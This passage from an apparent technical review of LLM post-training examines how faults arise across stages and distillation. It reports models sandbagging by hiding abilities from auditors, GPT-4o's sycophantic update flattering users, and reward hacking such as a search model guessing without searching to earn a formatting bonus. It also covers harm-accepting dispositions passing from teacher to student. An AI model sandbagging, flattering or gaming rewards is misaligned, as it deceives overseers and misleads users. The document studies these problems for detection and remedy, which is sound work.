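False alarms make the task harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute examined five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities on certain tests, and three were harmless but had distracting quirks. After spending up to 160 person-hours studying the models' outputs and internal activity, the team classified only one model correctly and flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. When the team was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

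Training was still the most useful tool. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it worked better as a remedy for sandbagging than as a way to detect it. A short extra training stage can therefore expose a model's hidden ability.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform never has to reason about doing so, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning. But the single demonstration that worked well in their tests might not work on a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal.

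The planting method can also distort the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models in which other researchers had used SFT to plant a hidden decision rule. The training had damaged the models' conversation and made their reasoning look unnatural. Retraining them with DPO repaired much of this damage. The logit lens, a tool that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words, became better at revealing the rule in the models that recovered most. Auditors who tested the tool only on the damaged models would have underestimated it. Planting faults with documents can cause the opposite error, because it may leave traces of the topic in the model's activity even on unrelated text, making the fault unrealistically easy to find.

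Planted faults also do not show how often ordinary post-training produces such problems. Anthropic's experiment comes closer because the researchers did not plant the broad misalignment itself, but they still supplied the cheats and the environments where those cheats worked.

OpenAI's study includes a small test of more natural faults, in which researchers trained GPT-4o on human-written answers, some of them wrong or insecure. Bad answers caused only slightly more misalignment than good ones, and almost none appeared in models that still wrote coherently. The toxic persona was hardly active, although its activity had perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models when the faults were planted. This measure may therefore be an unreliable way to detect faults that come from ordinary human mistakes.

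## Accounts from developers who run post-training pipelines

Developers have published several accounts of accidental faults. These accounts cover training at a scale that outside researchers can rarely match, including models already in public use, and some describe how staff traced a fault to its source. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a company that changes a reward, filters its data and withdraws a product feature within a few weeks has no control group and cannot tell which step solved the problem. Companies also choose what to disclose. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, points out that the published record consists of the small fraction of runs that worked.

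### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a habit spread from one part of training to others. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

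Use of the words rose more with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. The increase was concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI had instructed the personality to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. But mentions had kept rising with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

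To find the source, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses that the model had written to the same task during RL, some with creature words and some without. For a reward signal $k$ and a dataset $d$, the comparison amounts to

$$u_{k,d} = \bar r_{k,d}(\text{with a creature word}) - \bar r_{k,d}(\text{without one})$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. One signal stood out. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The search worked because OpenAI could still examine each reward separately. In a combined score, a small bonus for goblins would have been much harder to spot. It also helped that users and staff had already noticed which words to look for.

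OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit also appeared without it. Staff tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The words also reached a later stage, because OpenAI reuses some responses from RL as SFT examples. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also suspiciously common, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. SFT trains a model on a response regardless of where it came from, so the model can learn the tic as part of an ordinary answer.

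OpenAI measured the rise in creature words, their concentration in the Nerdy personality, the higher reward they received, and their presence in the SFT data. It inferred that the reward caused the habit, that the habit spread from Nerdy to other responses, and that SFT reinforced it. Creature words rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, which is good evidence that the habit spread. A training run without the Nerdy reward would be a much stronger test, but OpenAI does not report one.

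The role of SFT is the least certain. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have included the faulty reward as well as the affected SFT data. Researchers could separate the effects of the two by training two models with the same rewards and removing the creature words from only one model's SFT data.

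OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. It therefore added an instruction in Codex to suppress that model's mentions of goblins, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want them back. The instruction hides the habit but doesn't remove it from the model's weights.

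### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious fault in an update to GPT-4o, fully released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

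One of the changes was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately can miss this. For example, if the main reward favours a balanced answer over an agreeable one by 3 points, and each of two changes favours the agreeable answer by 2, the balanced answer wins by 1 point with either change alone but loses by 1 with both. A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether a user liked a response because it was right or because it agreed with them.

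OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. But the measures OpenAI uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so the tests are unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to seek users' approval.

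Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Most of their concerns were about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other early signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

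OpenAI published this explanation a week after the release and called it an early assessment. It does not report retraining the model with each change left out in turn, so the weakened main reward is a plausible but undemonstrated cause. Sycophancy can also come from the models that write preference data, as it did in OLMo 3. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. The second commitment may matter more for unexpected faults, such as the goblins, because developers would not have thought to test for them.

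### How specialists become one model

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi used multi-teacher on-policy distillation to merge specialists into MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers first run SFT on a broad dataset, then train several copies of the resulting checkpoint with RL, each in one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. These specialists become the teachers, with frozen weights.

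The student starts from the same SFT checkpoint. It receives a prompt and writes a response, which the training system sends to the teacher for that domain. The teacher writes nothing itself. It only calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token that the student wrote. The advantage of token $y_t$ is then

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

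If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.9, the advantage is 0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gave it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. The advantage is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The average advantage over the student's responses is the negative of the KL divergence in DeepSeek's loss. Researchers call this divergence the reverse KL because it is averaged over the student's responses rather than the teacher's.

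A student can learn from far fewer examples with a teacher than with a checker, because the teacher gives a number for every token and the checker gives only one for the whole response. Some developers combine the two. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes adding an ordinary RL advantage to the advantage from the teacher, so that a correct answer still gets some credit even if the teacher would have written it differently.

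Competition between skills was the main reason for adopting the method, but developers also give other reasons. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA kept adding training environments to its joint RL run until each domain had only a few examples in any batch. Lambert and Timbers add that specialists suit large organisations, which can train them in parallel. In MiMo's version, a failed run or a change of settings for one teacher does not affect the others. The method results in a complicated history of checkpoints. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert describes industry pipelines as having a "shocking number of stages", with models that fork and merge.

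Ma and colleagues compared the main ways of combining skills, starting each from the same SFT checkpoint of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement over that checkpoint remained in the combined model.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction-following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from specialists | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
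| RL on all domains together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' responses | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| RL on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

Training on one domain after another preserved less of the model's mathematical ability than any other method except averaging. Mathematics was the second domain in the sequence, and the model's accuracy on it fell during the next stage, software engineering, which overwrote some of what the model had learned.

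The evidence that distillation outperforms joint RL is weaker. Most of the advantage comes from software engineering, where distillation scored 50.4% and joint RL scored 48.8%, a difference of eight tasks out of 500. Ma and colleagues were also testing their own method.

### What the student loses

After distillation, MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its best teacher on most tests. But on BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching, the teacher scored 51.7 and the student 45.4, up from 42.5 before distillation. On creative writing, the student fell from 90.1 to 86.2. No specialist had outscored the student's earlier checkpoint on that test, so distillation weakened an ability the model already had.

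These results are also an example of selective reporting. Ma and colleagues later published the same model's scores on seven tests, all with RL-trained teachers. That restriction excludes BrowseComp and creative writing, which had the two largest losses in the original report. The largest remaining loss is 2.2 points.

NVIDIA's account of Nemotron 3 Ultra is more informative because it includes scores from successive checkpoints. The model went through SFT and joint RL, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialist models.

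| Test | After SFT | After joint RL | After first distillation | After second distillation | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Web searching (BrowseComp) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Avoiding false claims (OmniScience) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
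| Expert-level questions (HLE) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The student outperformed its specialist on terminal tasks but closed only 17% of the gap on expert-level questions. NVIDIA attributes the weak result to coverage. The reasoning specialist had learned from a large set of solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the student had never seen. Distillation scores only the student's own outputs, so it can't teach reasoning that the student almost never produces.

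A related problem arose when a specialist teacher and the student had learned from different SFT data. The student's responses were then unlike the teacher's training data, which made the teacher's probabilities less reliable. NVIDIA addressed this by giving the student a brief extra round of SFT on examples from the teacher's training data. On GDPval, a test of professional office work, the student scored 28.9 before distillation, 35.3 after distillation alone and 46.7 with the extra SFT, close to the teacher's 49.5. NVIDIA does not give a score for the extra SFT without distillation, so some of the gain may have come directly from the new examples. The extra SFT made almost no difference on expert-level questions.

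NVIDIA and DeepSeek disagree about how much of the teacher's output to pass on to the student. DeepSeek passes on the full distribution because it considers the single-token version too noisy. NVIDIA tried broader matching, but it did consistently worse on some agentic tests. NVIDIA suspects that the full distribution is misleading when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write, because the teacher is unreliable there.

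Response length can cause another imbalance. *Open-MOPD* (2026) describes experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model in which every prompt went to the right teacher, yet the student learned some domains much better than others. The loss was summed over tokens, so domains with long responses dominated it. If a coding response has 20,000 tokens and a refusal has 200, coding gets 99% of the weight even when both domains have the same number of prompts. Ma and colleagues avoid this by dividing each response's total loss by its length.

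### What the student inherits

A student can also learn faults from a teacher's scores. In one experiment in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a Qwen3-4B teacher gave higher token scores to overlong, repetitive responses, and the student learned to write them. With a different teacher that scored correct and shorter responses higher, the student's accuracy improved by 16.2 points.

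Character faults can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people in pursuit of an operational goal, and another to avoid that risk. Neither copy differed significantly from the original on two standard tests of refusing harmful requests. Two smaller student models then wrote their own answers to 6,943 ordinary knowledge questions, and one of the trained copies, acting as the teacher, scored their tokens. The table shows how often the students later chose to avoid harm in workplace scenarios.

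| Teacher that scored the answers | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-accepting copy | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Harm-avoiding copy | 35.8% | 42.5% |

The students never saw any text from a teacher, and the questions had nothing to do with safety. Even so, the harm-accepting teacher made both students more willing to take the risk. The harm-avoiding teacher had little effect on the Qwen student. In a related experiment, students learned from the teachers' written answers and then went through preference training, which made them more cautious. Those taught by the harm-accepting copy remained less cautious than those taught by the original model.

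This is a concern for pipelines with many specialists, because narrow RL can teach cheating. NVIDIA's software engineering specialist had to fix bugs in real projects whose correct fixes were already public, so its developers permanently deleted the later history from each copy of the project and blocked commands that could download it. If the specialist had learned to look up the answers, it might have passed the habit on through its token scores. But each specialist is a separate frozen model, so developers can test it before merging. Tang and Yen's results suggest that these tests should include decisions with conflicting goals, since tests of refusal alone would have missed the difference.

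Developers can also use an earlier version of the student as one of the teachers, to protect behaviour that no specialist covers. NVIDIA did this for Nemotron 3 Ultra and again for the later model described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. In the later model, this self-teaching made up 10% of the mixture, and four specialists made up the rest. MiMo's decline in creative writing suggests that this protection may be incomplete.

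### Rufus-Air and its eight stages

A smaller project shows how hard it can be to track losses through a long sequence of stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon post-trained a public base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, without merging specialist models. After SFT, the team used RL for reasoning, coding, instruction-following, general tool use, coding agents and web search, and finally RL against a learned reward model. They broadly put rewards that are hard to exploit first and the learned reward last, so that the model would spend less time training against a reward it could exploit. They acknowledge that this order does not protect earlier skills, because every stage changes the same weights.

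In the web search stage, an AI judge scored the answers, and its scores were noisy. The usual version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If $k$ of $G$ responses succeed and all the successes earn the same reward, a success then has the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(G-k)(G-1)}{kG}}$$

The formula no longer accounts for the size of the reward. With one success among 16 responses, the advantage is 3.75 whether the judge scored that response 1 point above the rest or only 0.1, a difference that may be just noise. Chang and colleagues ran the stage with and without the division. Without it, the model scored higher on held-out questions at every comparison point (55.8 to 64.8, against 49.7 to 58.7). Few developers' accounts include a controlled test of information lost inside a reward, as this one does.

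The model also exploited some of the rewards. In the search stage, it earned a bonus for correctly formatted answers by guessing without searching, so the team removed the bonus. In the instruction-following stage, rewarding optional content as well as required content led to long, redundant responses written to satisfy every possible criterion.

The learned reward model gave the rejected responses in one dataset an average score of 12.1 and the chosen responses in another an average of −4.2, although Chang and colleagues warn that scores from different datasets share no common zero. Their length penalty still depended on the zero point, because it lowered the scores of overlong responses only if those scores were positive. Shifting all the scores by an arbitrary amount would therefore change which responses received the penalty.

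The choice of prompts also affected skills that the last stage was not meant to change. Training on an unfiltered set noticeably damaged coding and instruction-following. With a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. The team found these side effects in trial runs and chose a filtered set, after which the scores it monitored moved by no more than 1.3 points.

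The coding-agent stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the final model scored 65.6% again. There were two stages between the last two measurements, and nobody had run the test after the first, so the team couldn't tell which stage caused the drop.

The change is 11 bugs out of 500, so it may not reflect a real loss. One checkpoint scored 71.1 and 73.4 in two evaluations on GPQA, a science test, and repeated runs of a mathematics test differed by 4.6 points. Many of the differences between stages are no larger than these. Comparing checkpoints therefore requires repeated measurements as well as a test at every boundary between stages.

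### A record of failed runs

Verma's book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, covers RLVR on one or a few GPUs. It is useful because it is organised as a series of projects, each ending in a failure and leading to the next project. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For this symptom, Verma advises examining the parts of the reward separately and checking what the model is doing, much as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins.

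Some of the failures were in the measurements. A 36-question test and a 500-question version ranked the models differently. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500, so a small test can easily favour the wrong checkpoint. Verma also describes a bug in masking (choosing which tokens count towards the loss) that ruins SFT without any obvious sign. Similar software bugs weakened the SFT baselines in comparisons with merged training.

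These are one person's experiences with small models, so they can't show how common each failure is elsewhere. But they suggest that large developers' reports leave out many ordinary failures, since even a small project produced enough of them to fill a long book.

### Where the warnings came from

Neither fault in OpenAI's products was first found by a routine test. Tests between stages might have caught them earlier, but the published ones mostly measure skill. NVIDIA compared Nemotron 3 Ultra's checkpoints on 11 tests. One measures false claims, and its results improved greatly after joint RL and the first distillation, but none measures sycophancy, deception or sabotage. The stage-by-stage results for Rufus-Air include no test of honesty or safety, even though harmlessness was one aim of its last stage. A change like the one in GPT-4o could persist through every later stage of either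 pipeline without affecting these scores.

| Case | What was lost | What revealed it | Time to discovery | Did a stage boundary help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Which quality earned the reward; probably also the origin of reused responses | Complaints and a word count, then a comparison of separate rewards | Four to six months from first notice to cause | Partly: separate reward records identified the source, but reused responses may have carried the habit into SFT |
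| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Why users approved; influence of the main reward | Early use and user feedback | Two days after full release | No: separate tests of each change gave false reassurance |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Some search skill from a teacher; some of the student's own creative writing | Scores before and after distillation | By the end of the stage | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Reasoning that the student rarely attempted | Scores for each checkpoint and specialist | By the end of the stage | Yes, for skills |
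| Rufus-Air | Possibly a small gain in fixing software bugs | Final evaluation | Two stages later | Only partly: nobody ran the test at the boundary in between |
| Verma's run with a rising reward | Accuracy | A separate accuracy test | The reward rose for 1,302 steps | No: the fault arose within one stage |
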